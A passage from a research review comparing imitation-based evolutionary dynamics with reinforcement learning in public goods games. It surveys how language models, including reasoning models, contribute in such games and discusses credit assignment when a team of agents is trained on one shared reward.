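At T = 0, this equation is the replicator equation. In *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) describe the first part as making rewarding actions more likely and the part containing T as a tendency to randomise. Mintz and Fu follow their derivation and conclude that some reinforcement learning is "an evolutionary process within an agent between actions".

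However, the symbol x means different things in the two models. In the evolutionary model, x = 0.3 means that three players in ten always contribute, while in the learning model it means that a single agent contributes in three rounds out of ten. That agent's two available actions compete with each other, and one can win without any agent dying or copying another.

Researchers disagree about whether the term containing T corresponds to anything in biology. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats it as mutation, while *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) allows it to be read as either mutation in a population or exploration by a learner. Galstyan (2009), in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi--Agent Learning*, writes that it has no direct analogue in population biology.

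Both readings capture something, as a comparison with ordinary mutation shows. If players switch to a randomly chosen behaviour at rate μ, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(m − 1) + μ(1/2 − x)

Mutation and exploration both keep contributions from dying out, but mutation produces contributors at the same rate however little they earn, whereas a Boltzmann learner tries an action less often the lower its estimate of that action's value. At m = 0.4, a mutation rate of 0.01 keeps about 0.8% of players contributing, and halving the rate halves that share. At the same m, halving a Boltzmann learner's temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces its contribution rate from about 0.2% to 0.0006%.

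The equation also applies only to an idealised learner. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* states that the agent must update the values of all its actions at once and keep its temperature constant. Ordinary Q-learners do not meet the first condition. Kianercy and Galstyan mention that this can be remedied by dividing each update by how often the agent takes that action, so that rarely used actions catch up. Without this change, the link to evolution leaves out the outdated estimates that probably explain the high contributions in Mintz and Fu's simulations.

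### Information, time and inheritance

Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that imitation requires players to reveal both their behaviour and their payoffs, which is often unrealistic. They add that imitation uses only payoffs that players have already earned, while reinforcement learning can give weight to future rewards. The table shows the main differences.

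| | Imitation or inheritance | Q-learning from own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Another player's behaviour and payoff | The agent's own action and reward |
| What changes | The share of players with each behaviour | One agent's probability of each action |
| What is passed on | A whole behaviour, from one player to another | Value estimates, from one round to the next in the same agent |
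| Timescale | Copying events or generations | Rounds within one agent's life |
| Future rewards | Not considered | Considered if γ is above 0 |
| Source of variety | Mutation and mistaken copying | Exploration |

The table describes the simplest version of each model. A Q-learner that can see others' contributions is still not an imitator, as long as it judges actions by its own rewards. Evolutionary models that use birth and death don't require any player to observe a payoff, because the modeller applies the selection.

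Behaviour can also spread between AI agents through the people who use them. In a simulation by Willis and colleagues, users imitated each other by switching to programs that earned more, while the programs never changed. A result about imitation may therefore apply to how users choose agents in a market even when it does not apply to how any one agent learns.

### The own return at which contributions appear

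Zheng, Ou and colleagues report that Q-learning greatly lowers the multiplication factor (r) at which cooperation appears. Their figures come from two earlier studies, both co-authored by Zheng. The first, *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), placed 10,000 players on a grid. Each player started a game with its four nearest neighbours, so each game had five players (N = 5) and the dilemma existed for any r between 1 and 5.

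The second study, *Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also used groups of five on a grid, but its agents could contribute in one group and free ride in another. The table shows the thresholds above which contributions persisted in the two studies.

| Updating rule | r | m |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi rule, usual updating (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues) | 4.59 | 0.92 |
| Fermi rule, all players update together (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues) | 4.80 | 0.96 |
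| Q-learning (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues) | 3.29 | 0.66 |
| Traditional evolutionary game (Li and colleagues) | 4.80 | 0.96 |
| Q-learning, separate choice for each group (Li and colleagues) | 2.67 | 0.53 |

The Q-learners in the first study all updated at the same time, so 4.80 is a fairer comparison than 4.59. The reduction is therefore slightly larger than the drop from 4.59 to 3.29 in the study's headline figures.

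Even the imitators contributed at values of m below 1, which they would not do in a large well-mixed population. They did so because contributors on the grid form clusters. A player inside a cluster gets the full benefit of its neighbours' contributions, so players at the edge sometimes copy a contributor. In simulations of this kind, contributions often fall at first and then recover as the clusters grow. About 13% of players contributed at r = 4.60, just above the threshold.

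Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found that contributors among the Q-learners were scattered over the grid, with no obvious clusters. Contributions fell gradually from about half and then levelled off, which seemed to take longer than with the Fermi rule. The researchers explain the remaining contributions by considering an agent with more free riders than contributors among its neighbours. This agent earns more immediately by free riding, but doing so can lead to all its neighbours free riding too. Because it values future rewards, it sometimes contributes to avoid that outcome. Its estimates for the two actions stay close together, and which one is higher changes from time to time.

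This comparison changes more than the learning rule. The Q-learners could see whether contributors or free riders were in the majority among their neighbours, and they gave weight to future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9. A stateless learner that cares only about the present has neither advantage. The Q-learners also learned only from the game they started, although they took part in their neighbours' games too.

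These advantages seem to be essential, because cooperation did not emerge when Zheng, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate or lowered the discount factor far enough. The lower threshold is therefore evidence that patient agents with information about their neighbours can contribute where imitators do not, but it doesn't show that learning from one's own rewards is generally more cooperative than copying.

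Each of Li and colleagues' agents could see exactly how many others had contributed in the last round, as well as its own last action, so it could distinguish ten situations instead of three. It could also act differently in each group, which let it respond to free riders in one without withdrawing from the others. Either feature could explain why the threshold fell further, from 0.66 to 0.53. As m increased, contributions rose in two abrupt steps, first from none to a medium level and later to a high one. Low exploration and a high discount factor again helped contributions emerge.

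In a third version of their game, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues let players opt out for a fixed payoff of 1. The threshold for Q-learners fell to r = 2.02, just above 2, where a group of contributors starts to earn more than players who opt out. But between 2.13 and 2.50, a higher r led to fewer contributions, because agents hesitated between opting out and free riding, which made them harder for their neighbours to predict. Under imitation, contributing, free riding and opting out tend to replace one another in waves across the grid, which did not happen with Q-learning.

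Network structure can also have opposite effects under imitation and Q-learning. Well-connected players help cooperation spread in many imitation models, but they almost never cooperated in the Q-learning study of neighbourhood sizes.

### Learning agents under selection

Mintz and Fu combined learning and evolution by letting Q-learners die and reproduce while they learned. If each agent dies with probability d per round, it has 1/d rounds to learn on average. When d is low, behaviour depends mostly on learning, and as d rises, it depends more on which agents leave offspring. They report contributions over 1,000 rounds for one game, in which replacing dead agents with offspring raised contributions at some temperatures and had no effect at others. Temperature sets how much an agent explores, and all agents in these runs had the same temperature, so selection could not change how much they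 explored.

To find out whether selection would change exploration, the researchers turned to invasion fitness, a measure from evolutionary biology. They take a group in which every agent has the same temperature and replace one of them with a mutant that has a different temperature. Every agent starts by contributing half the time and learns, according to the averaged equations, until the group settles. Invasion fitness is

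mutant's payoff among the original agents − payoff of an agent in a group without mutants

If the result is positive, the mutant's temperature tends to spread. The method assumes that learning finishes long before selection acts, and that mutations are rare enough for one temperature to take over before the next appears.

In the linear game, invasion fitness is (m − 1) × (x' − x), where x' is the mutant's contribution rate and x is the rate of the others. A mutant with a lower temperature takes the action with the higher payoff more often, so it always has positive invasion fitness. When m is below 1, selection therefore lowers exploration, and the remaining contributions disappear. At m = 0.2, an agent with T = 0.25 contributes 4% of the time and earns about 0.1 more per round than agents with T = 0.5, which contribute 17% of the time.

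Selection can raise temperature in games with other reward formulas. Mintz and Fu examined three-player games in which each contribution costs 1 and the reward per player never falls as more players contribute. When the largest possible reward was above 3, selection raised temperature if the reward with two contributors exceeded a threshold that depended on the largest reward. When the largest reward was smaller, selection mostly lowered temperature. They conjecture this boundary from a search through this restricted class of games.

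A plausible reason is that agents that choose more randomly can let others contribute. Suppose each player receives 5 if one player contributes, 9.5 if two do and 10 if all three do. The third contribution adds only 0.5 for each player, which is less than the contributor gives up to make it. A mutant with T = 0.1 learns to contribute slightly more slowly than two partners with T = 0.05. As the partners contribute more, the mutant gains less from contributing, and it ends up almost always free riding while they contribute. It earns about 9.5, compared with 8.9 for an agent in a group of three with T = 0.05.

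Selection can thus favour a learning setting because of how the other agents adapt to it. A developer who kept the highest-earning agents from each team could end up selecting for agents that learn to contribute late. However, Mintz and Fu warn that chance can outweigh selection in small populations. Their calculations of how often a mutant takes over only generally support the results from the averaged equations.

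### Researchers who copy each other

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) uses an evolutionary model to study people who develop AI. Guidelines for ethical AI research had multiplied (the paper cites a survey that counted 84), but following them was voluntary and could be burdensome. In the model, 100 researchers work in groups of up to 20, which could represent laboratories or university departments, and each researcher decides whether to follow a proposed norm.

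Each researcher starts with 1 unit, and following the norm costs c. If enough members of a group follow it, nobody loses anything more. Otherwise, with probability q, every member loses a fraction L of the starting unit. This is a threshold game in which followers pay c whether or not the group succeeds. In a large population with random groups, following the norm raises a researcher's average payoff when

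q × L × (probability that the researcher's choice decides the outcome) > c

For example, suppose a group needs half its members to follow the norm, half of all researchers do so, and q × L is 0.5. A researcher working alone always decides the outcome, so following the norm is worthwhile if the sacrifice it requires is less than 0.5. This limit falls to 0.19 in a group of 4 and 0.09 in a group of 20.

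Instead of making this calculation, the researchers in the model compare their payoffs with those of a randomly chosen colleague and use the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy them, with κ = 0.2 and a mutation rate of 0.1. LaCroix and Mohseni found four patterns. In the first, everyone tended to ignore the norm. In the second, which was rare, everyone tended to follow it. In the other two, universal neglect and a mixture of followers and non-followers were both stable, but the population spent most of its time near universal neglect in one pattern and near the mixture in the other.

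Cooperation was more successful when it required less from each member, when groups were small, when a smaller share of members had to take part and when the expected loss from failure was larger. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend starting with small groups and modest, separate proposals instead of one that requires universal agreement. They also suggest that voluntary membership could help because people inclined to cooperate could join one another, but they did not simulate this. They present their conclusions as hypotheses for further testing.

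The effect of group size should carry over to own-reward learners that are regularly regrouped, because it comes from the chance that one choice decides the outcome. A learner in such a population faces the same average difference in payoff as the researchers do. But several assumptions would fail for AI agents that learn only from their own rewards:

- **Agents copy successful colleagues.** LaCroix and Mohseni explain that cooperation spreads when individuals see other groups succeed. A learner that sees only its own reward gets nothing from another team's success.
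- **Groups form at random from a large population.** A permanent team is different because non-followers always earn c more than the followers beside them. Copying within the team would therefore favour neglect even when each follower's choice is decisive, while an own-reward learner could still discover that following the norm pays.
- **Agents respond to the risk they perceive.** The model treats a 1% risk of losing everything like a certain loss of 1%. A learner reacts to losses it has experienced, and at a 1% risk it has a 37% chance of experiencing none in 100 failed rounds. Warnings would not change its behaviour unless they changed its reward, although they could influence a language model that reads them.

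LaCroix and Mohseni report that the direction of selection is the same for every positive strength of selection and every mutation rate short of complete randomness. The results are therefore robust to the settings of the copying rule, but this does not show what would happen under a different rule.

### Whether people copy or learn

The same question arises for the human researchers in the model, because people do not always copy those who earn more. In their review, Zheng, Ou and colleagues cite an experiment in which imitation could account for about 62% of people's strategic choices. That figure may overstate copying, since a person choosing between only two actions will often match a neighbour for other reasons. They also cite experiments in which people responded to what others did and not to what others earned.

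*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* tested the imitation model more directly by having people play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. The experiment found no evidence that players copied the neighbour who earned most, and the grid did not raise cooperation the way it does in simulations where players imitate. Between 25% and 45% of players almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They fit neither model well because they hardly changed their behaviour.

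Reinforcement learning may explain some of the behaviour that imitation does not. In group experiments, people often show conditional cooperation or a "moody" version of it, in which their response to others also depends on what they did last time. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) showed that reinforcement learning can produce both patterns. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) then compared this idea with people's choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with several players and a repeated public goods game, and concluded that it accounts for the moody pattern.

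A simple learning rule shows how this could work. Suppose a person in the four-player game is satisfied with any payoff above 13, tends to repeat an action that satisfied them and otherwise tends to switch. After contributing, they earn 16 if all the others contributed too, but 12 or less if anyone did not. They are therefore more likely to contribute again after a round of full contributions, which looks like conditional cooperation. After free riding, they earn at least 14 if anyone else contributed, so they tend to free ride again. They tend to switch only if nobody contributed, when they earn 10.

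This person appears to respond to others' contributions but only needs to know their own earnings. The patient Q-learner in the earlier four-player example also contributed after a round of full contributions, but it did so because it valued future rewards. Similar behaviour can come from satisfaction with past earnings, from foresight or from a preference for fairness, so a model that fits people's choices doesn't by itself show which of these produced them.

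Zheng, Ou and colleagues acknowledge that other models of limited rationality may reproduce the same behaviour, and that the basic principles of reinforcement learning still need more direct testing in experiments with people. They see imitation and reinforcement learning as complementary, since people switch between ways of deciding depending on the situation. Several simulations they review mix two rules in one population, and often some mixture produces more cooperation than either rule alone.

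An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by using a fixed group with an own return of 1.1, whose members don't know the payoff formula but can see one another's choices and earnings. Contributions should eventually rise if people learn mainly from their own earnings, but fall if they mainly copy the highest earner, because that person would still be a free rider.

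## Language models in contribution games

In a typical public goods experiment, a program prompts a language model for its contribution, giving it the rules, the round number and a record of earlier rounds. The program then calculates everyone's payoff, adds the results to the record and sends the next prompt. The model's parameters stay fixed, so its contributions can change only through new text in the prompt or random variation in its replies. It has no stored value estimates to update, and it usually does not copy the rule of a player that earned more.

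Games with language models are much shorter than learning simulations. Mintz and Fu's Q-learners played 500 rounds, while the language models discussed here mostly played between 5 and 15. A language model also has no learning rate, and it can draw only on the earlier rounds that the experimenter includes in the record.

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each next word, not how strongly it responds to rewards. For a Boltzmann Q-learner, shrinking every payoff makes choices more random, so defection falls towards 50%. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of scaling every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mistral Large tended to defect more when the stakes were higher, as the learning formula predicts, but GPT-4o defected more when they were lower.

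### Reasoning models and the choice of a sanctioning group

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found more free riding among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than among ordinary models. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents running on the same model chose to join either a group that allowed sanctions, called the sanctioning institution, or one that didn't. They then decided how much of 20 tokens to put into their group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning institution could spend another 20 tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

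The design follows a 2006 experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach found that people gradually moved to the sanctioning group. The table compares their participants with the models. The first four models are ordinary, and the rest are OpenAI reasoning models, with o3-mini at three reasoning-effort settings.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Choices of the sanctioning group |
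|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | not reported | 93% (final rounds) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | nearly 100% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |

The ordinary models raised their contributions to a high level and kept them there, while o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini kept giving about 10 tokens whatever happened. The remaining two swung between high and low contributions. All of these models appeared between May 2024 and January 2025, so they are several generations old.

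The free riding came mainly from the two o1 models. With o3-mini, average contributions rose with more reasoning, which is hard to explain if reasoning itself causes free riding. But contributions at the high setting were split, with agents giving at least 15 tokens in 66% of cases and 5 or fewer in 30%. The researchers ran o3-mini at the high setting and o1-preview only once each because they could not afford more runs.

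Several features of the design could account for part of the gap. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and none had a counterpart that differed only in whether it reasoned, so other differences in training may matter. The prompt set no goal, but it showed each agent its total payoff so far, its rank and what the others had earned. When agents chose a group, the prompt also included an instruction to reason deeply about the best strategy. A model trained extensively on problems that have a correct answer may treat this as an instruction to maximise its own payoff.

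The two groups also had different incentives. If all seven agents join the same group, m is about 0.23, and an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them. But in the sanctioning group, it loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token to punish it. Even a selfish agent would contribute if it expected this, so high contributions in the sanctioning group do not prove concern for the others. o1-mini usually chose the group without sanctions. One of its explanations was that nothing there enforced cooperation, so contributing 0 would maximise its payoff.

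Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify such explanations. Among models whose contributions rose, 92% of the explanations for contributing mentioned fostering cooperation, compared with 28% for o1-mini. But 85% of the explanations from these cooperative models also mentioned the agent's own payoff. The models may have differed from o1-mini more in how they expected the other agents to respond than in their goals. Explanations are weak evidence, though, because a model can give a reason that did not determine its choice.

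High contributions did not always mean high earnings. GPT-4o contributed less than the other ordinary models but earned the most, about 48 tokens per round. o3-mini at its high setting earned 37, less than the 40 that each agent would have received if nobody had contributed or punished. Every model spent more on rewards than on punishment, unlike people in the 2006 experiment, who punished more than they rewarded.

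A larger comparison, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, did not find the same effect of reasoning. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in six games. Several model families included both ordinary and "thinking" versions. On average, the thinking versions played no further from the best outcome for the group than the ordinary ones did. Instructing a model to reason step by step made no difference either.

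This is better evidence about reasoning itself, because some comparisons are between versions of the same model. But the average covers all six games, so results from the other five could hide a fall in contributions to the public goods game. The newest of the 41 models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, have at most 35 billion parameters, so neither study shows how the largest commercial reasoning models of late 2026 would play.

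### The size of r and the language of the prompt

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues also ran a three-player public goods game, in English and in Vietnamese. Each agent either contributed 10 or kept it, and all agents knew the game would last ten rounds. The researchers set r to 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, which makes m about 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all from 2024.

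Contributions were generally higher when r was higher, for every model and in both languages. They typically started between 40% and 60% and then declined. By the last rounds, most agents had settled on keeping their 10.

The prompt instructed each agent to maximise its own payoff. In a single round, contributing nothing would achieve this at all three values of r. However, the prompt's worked examples showed that an agent contributing alone would lose 6.3 at r = 1.1 but only 0.3 at r = 2.9. The models may have contributed more at higher r because a lone contributor would lose less. They may also have contributed to encourage the others to do so in later rounds.

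An own-reward learner reacts to r in the same direction. At T = 0.5, the resting-point formula gives contribution rates of 22%, 34% and 48% for these three games. The learner needs experience to reach those rates, while a language model can respond to r in the first round.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found no such response when they changed the multiplier in their game. At r = 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5, Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 94% at all three values, and o1-mini contributed 20%, 27% and 7%. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different ranges of m. With all seven agents in one group, these multipliers give an m between 0.17 and 0.36, which is just below the lowest value in the three-player game. Llama was also already contributing almost everything, and the researchers ran each of the new values only once.

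Contributions tended to start higher and fall more gradually in English than in Vietnamese. When the prompt gave agents a cooperative personality, the gap between the languages reached 29 percentage points. GPT-4o had the widest gap, while Mistral Large contributed almost equally in both languages. When the prompt described the agents as selfish, no model contributed more than about 2% of the time.

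Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest that models draw on different norms from their training data in each language. A simpler explanation is that the models may understand Vietnamese less well. In the prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs were penalties, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the stakes were low. Their account of language in this two-player game is also inconsistent, because the main text links Vietnamese to frequent constant defection while the appendix links it to the most unconditional cooperation. Whatever the cause, a developer who translates a team's instructions cannot assume that the agents will contribute as before.

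### Whether models adjust during a game

In most experiments with people, contributions start near half of the endowment and then fall. Language models often match the start but not the decline. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) compared eleven models with people. By a standard the researchers set in advance, eight models contributed about as much as people did in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed exactly the same amount, and one contributed less.

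*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) offers an explanation based on level-k reasoning, in which a player reasons a fixed number of steps, k, about what others will do. In the usual example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players don't reason about the others, and their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks 33, and a level-2 player expects others to pick 33 and picks 22. A player who reasoned through unlimited steps would pick 0. People's first guesses average about 37.

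A static player keeps the same level for the whole game instead of revising its view of the others. Teo proposes that training links each type of game to a level, which a model retrieves when it encounters that type of game. He tested this on one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from 2024, using 360 combinations of size (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), temperature, numerical precision, wording and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions.

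Groups of four agents played ten rounds with m = 0.4. Contributions, out of a possible 20 tokens, rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on model size. In Teo's comparison data from humans, they fell by 0.91 per round. The largest instruction-trained model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But except in one case that did not recur, it did not cut its contribution in the last round, even when told in the prompt that the round was the last. Teo concludes that the model reacted to the type of game but did not work out what its position in the game implied.

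The agents may have responded to each other even though their contributions stayed flat. Teo also told each model what the others contributed on average and asked for its own contribution. For every extra token from the others, the largest model gave about 0.5 to 0.7 more, much like people who cooperate conditionally. If four identical agents respond like this and start at similar levels, they have little to respond to, so their contributions can stay flat. Adding a constant free rider to the group would help show whether the agents ignore each other or respond but start at similar levels.

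Level-k reasoning is also hard to detect in a linear public goods game. A player that maximises its own payoff contributes nothing at level 1 or any higher level, so you cannot tell from its contributions how many steps of reasoning it took. Teo instead treats a stronger response to others' contributions as a sign of deeper reasoning. Even in the number game, the largest model he tested always picked 44.4, which does not match any level. That number is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have started from 100 instead of 50. Teo's account is a single-author working draft, and so far it fits one older model family better than language models in general.

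Other models do change how much they contribute. Contributions fell in the three-player game and among o1-mini agents, and Hu and colleagues found a decline for DeepSeek-V3 in anonymous groups. Teo's main counterexample is Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 38 games, including public goods games with m at 0.8, 0.5 and a lower value. Teo reports that cooperation varied 48-fold across 25 models, and that the models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end.

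Teo suggests that only models larger than his can reason backwards from the end of a game. The much larger Qwen3-235B often contributed nothing in the final round of the threshold game described earlier, which fits this idea. Instructions could also matter, since the agents in the three-player game were told to maximise their own payoff.

Findings on the effect of model size also conflict. In Teo's experiments, larger models contributed somewhat less in the later rounds. Kumar and colleagues found that, on average across the six games they studied, larger models played closer to the best outcome for the group. Both effects were small, and the second may not apply to public goods games, where only 2.4% of play came near that outcome.

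### Similar models as partners

Most of these experiments use groups made up of copies of one model. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) instead paired 23 open-weight models from eight families with each other and with themselves, making 276 pairs. They measured each pair's similarity by giving both models the same texts and comparing their patterns of internal activity. On Wikipedia texts, the pairs scored between 0.11 and 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

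In the public goods game, each of two agents started with $100 and decided in each of five rounds how much to put into a pot, which grew by 30% before they split it equally. Each dollar contributed therefore returned 65 cents to each agent (m = 0.65). After every round, each agent saw the other's choice and reasoning. Potter and colleagues measured how much money each agent had at the end. A pair's combined money grows by 30 cents for each dollar contributed, so pairs that ended with more money must have contributed more.

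More similar pairs did end up richer. The researchers estimate that raising similarity from 0 to 1 would increase an agent's final assets by 30% to 35%. The effect remained after they allowed for differences in general ability, and they found in a separate analysis that it did not arise simply because similar models chose similar amounts. Similarity in the early stages of processing mattered most, which suggests that it helps if two models interpret words the same way.

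The effect was much smaller when the researchers controlled for whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family, divided text into the same units or differed in size. Similarity was still the strongest predictor across the cooperation games, but the difference between the least and most similar pairs was only about 0.06 standard deviations.

Similar pairs also produced fewer distinct ideas in writing tasks. Potter and colleagues did not study coding teams, but if this carries over to software, nine coders running on one model might share the testing more readily but come up with the same tests.

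### Game behaviour and performance in a team

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour in games predicts how well it works in a team. Running all six games once took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one team project, so games would be a quick way to screen models.

In each project, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report. The tasks covered ecology, faulty sensor readings, medical biomarkers and the mapping of natural resources. The teams in a project shared a budget of $0.50 to $10. The researchers ran 17,388 projects, and a language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

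The numbers in the table are regression coefficients, not simple correlations. Each is the predicted change in a score when a model's behaviour in one game is one standard deviation higher and its other game results, size and benchmark scores are held constant.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in a weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
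| Contribution in a threshold game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Contribution to the group's pot in the public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Tokens taken in the O-ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Amount taken from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (unclear) |
| Amount taken when others can impose fines | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

Models that contributed more in the public goods game produced reports that were less accurate and much less complete but scored higher for quality. A developer who chose models by their contributions could therefore get a team that finishes less of its work.

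Kumar and colleagues emphasise the O-ring game, the only one with a clear negative result on all three measures. Players take tokens from a common stock to raise the quality of their own work, and the group's output depends on the product of those quality levels. The researchers interpret taking many tokens as a failure to conserve shared resources. But if all ten players take the same whole number of tokens, they succeed only when each takes at least 6. A model that takes very few is not cooperating either, so it is hard to draw advice from the result.

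The coefficients may also be less certain than they look. The analysis has 3,473 observations but only 41 models, and each model's game results are the same in all of its observations. The equation has no separate term for other differences between models, so its margins of error are probably too narrow. The large, opposite effects on quality in the last two rows also suggest that the effects of two very similar games are hard to separate in this analysis.

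Kumar and colleagues describe their results as predictive associations, not causes. The agents in the science projects also had no private earnings to protect, so an agent gained nothing by doing little. The projects therefore test coordination and skill more than willingness to give something up.

### Whether models recognise the game

Economists have written about the public goods game for decades, and language models were probably trained on much of that work. A model might recognise the game and repeat an answer it has learned, which would be little evidence of how it would act in a job not described as a game. Both Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues named the game in their prompts.

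Some models may be recalling textbook answers. When explaining its contribution decisions, o1-mini appealed to game theory 36% of the time, compared with 4% for the models whose contributions rose. In Potter and colleagues' version of the number game, GPT-OSS-20B always chose 0, the textbook solution, whatever its partner did. Neither observation proves recall, since a capable model could also work out these answers from the rules.

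Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested the objection by presenting the game as a community project in which members make investments. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94%, as before. For o1-mini, the share of contributions of 5 tokens or less fell from 69% to 46%. They conclude that the basic pattern held, which is fair, but the size of the drop suggests that the wording affected o1-mini's contributions. They ran the new version only once for each model, so chance could also explain the difference.

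*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by turning the game into workplace decisions. In one version, four members of a laboratory decide how much of their research budgets to put towards shared equipment. In another, four colleagues can pay into a common training budget. Both are closer to the work of an AI team, but the prompts still state that the money will be multiplied and split equally, a formula the coders in the sepsis project did not have. A model could recognise the game from that formula without seeing its name.

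Recall cannot explain all the results, however. The same textbooks report that people contribute less when they play repeatedly, but ten of the eleven models in the August 2026 comparison did not reproduce that decline.

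## Training a whole team on one shared reward

Developers trained the language models in those games one at a time, and each player kept its own earnings. A developer who controls a whole team can instead train its agents together and give every agent the same score for the team's result. This shared reward removes the incentive to free ride within the team, but makes it harder for an agent to learn what its own work achieved.

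### Incentives and credit

In the running example with nine coders, an agent that moves 10 units of effort from its own module to testing lowers its own score by 8 and raises the total of all nine scores by 8. If each agent's reward is the average of the nine scores, the same move raises its reward by about 0.9, so no agent can gain by leaving the testing to others.

The four-player game illustrates the drawback. When every agent receives the average payoff, each agent's reward is 10 plus 1.5 for every agent that contributes everything. The table compares two attempts.

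| Attempt | A, B and C | D | Reward for every agent | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contribute | free rides | 14.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | free ride | contributes | 11.5 | −1.5 |

A policy-gradient learner that compares each attempt's reward with the average makes every action in attempt 1 more likely, including D's free riding. It also makes D's contribution in attempt 2 less likely, although that contribution raised everyone's reward from 10 to 11.5. This is the credit-assignment problem, which can make agents lazy.

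Over many attempts these errors cancel out, because D's contribution adds 1.5 whatever the others do. But the number of attempts needed to measure one agent's effect grows in proportion to its number of teammates, so a team of 100 needs about 33 times as many as a team of four. For example, if D contributes in one of two attempts and each of the others contributes at random half the time, the attempt with D's contribution earns the lower reward 11% of the time in a team of four and 23% of the time in a team of nine.

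An agent may also stop trying before the errors cancel out. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that once one agent has learned to do something useful, a second agent's experiments can disrupt that work and lower the shared reward, so the second agent learns to stay inactive. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) notes that rewarding each agent only for its own behaviour discourages laziness. But for work such as testing the whole system, individual rewards would bring back the original dilemma.

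### Estimating each agent's contribution

Researchers have two standard remedies. A counterfactual baseline compares the team's reward with an estimate of what the team would have received if one agent had acted differently. In the example, it would credit D with 1.5 for contributing, whatever the others did. Value factorisation splits an estimate of the team's total value into one part per agent, so that each agent can improve the total by improving its own part.

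For language models, these estimates can take a lot of compute. *COSAC* (2026) proposes a counterfactual method that takes less, for teams whose members act in a fixed order. It credits each agent for its direct contribution and for its effect on the agents that act after it. The method calculates both from attempts the team has already made, without training a separate model to estimate values.

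Zhang and colleagues found that the second agent in a pair often just copied the first. They estimate credit by hiding one step from the model and measuring how much its next output changes. They average the result over similar steps in other attempts because a single attempt is unreliable. They also tried telling the agents not to give trivial replies. This raised the pair's score on the mathematics problems from 74.4 to 75.6, but the second agent still had less influence than before training.

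### How Avalon-M1 trains a team

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, did not estimate individual credit at all. They cite earlier experiments with the video game StarCraft, in which agents that learned from the team reward alone did as well as agents trained with credit-assignment methods. Their own model has 120 billion parameters and learned from 147 types of task, including software projects, scientific research and financial trading. A team attempt at a task works as follows:

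1. A lead agent, which the researchers call the CEO, reads the task, plans a team and hires up to eight specialists. It writes a role for each one, such as "Data Engineer". All the agents use the same model weights, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done.
2. The agents work on shared files and communicate through a message board, direct messages and an archive of documents. Any agent can also read everything that a teammate has read or written.
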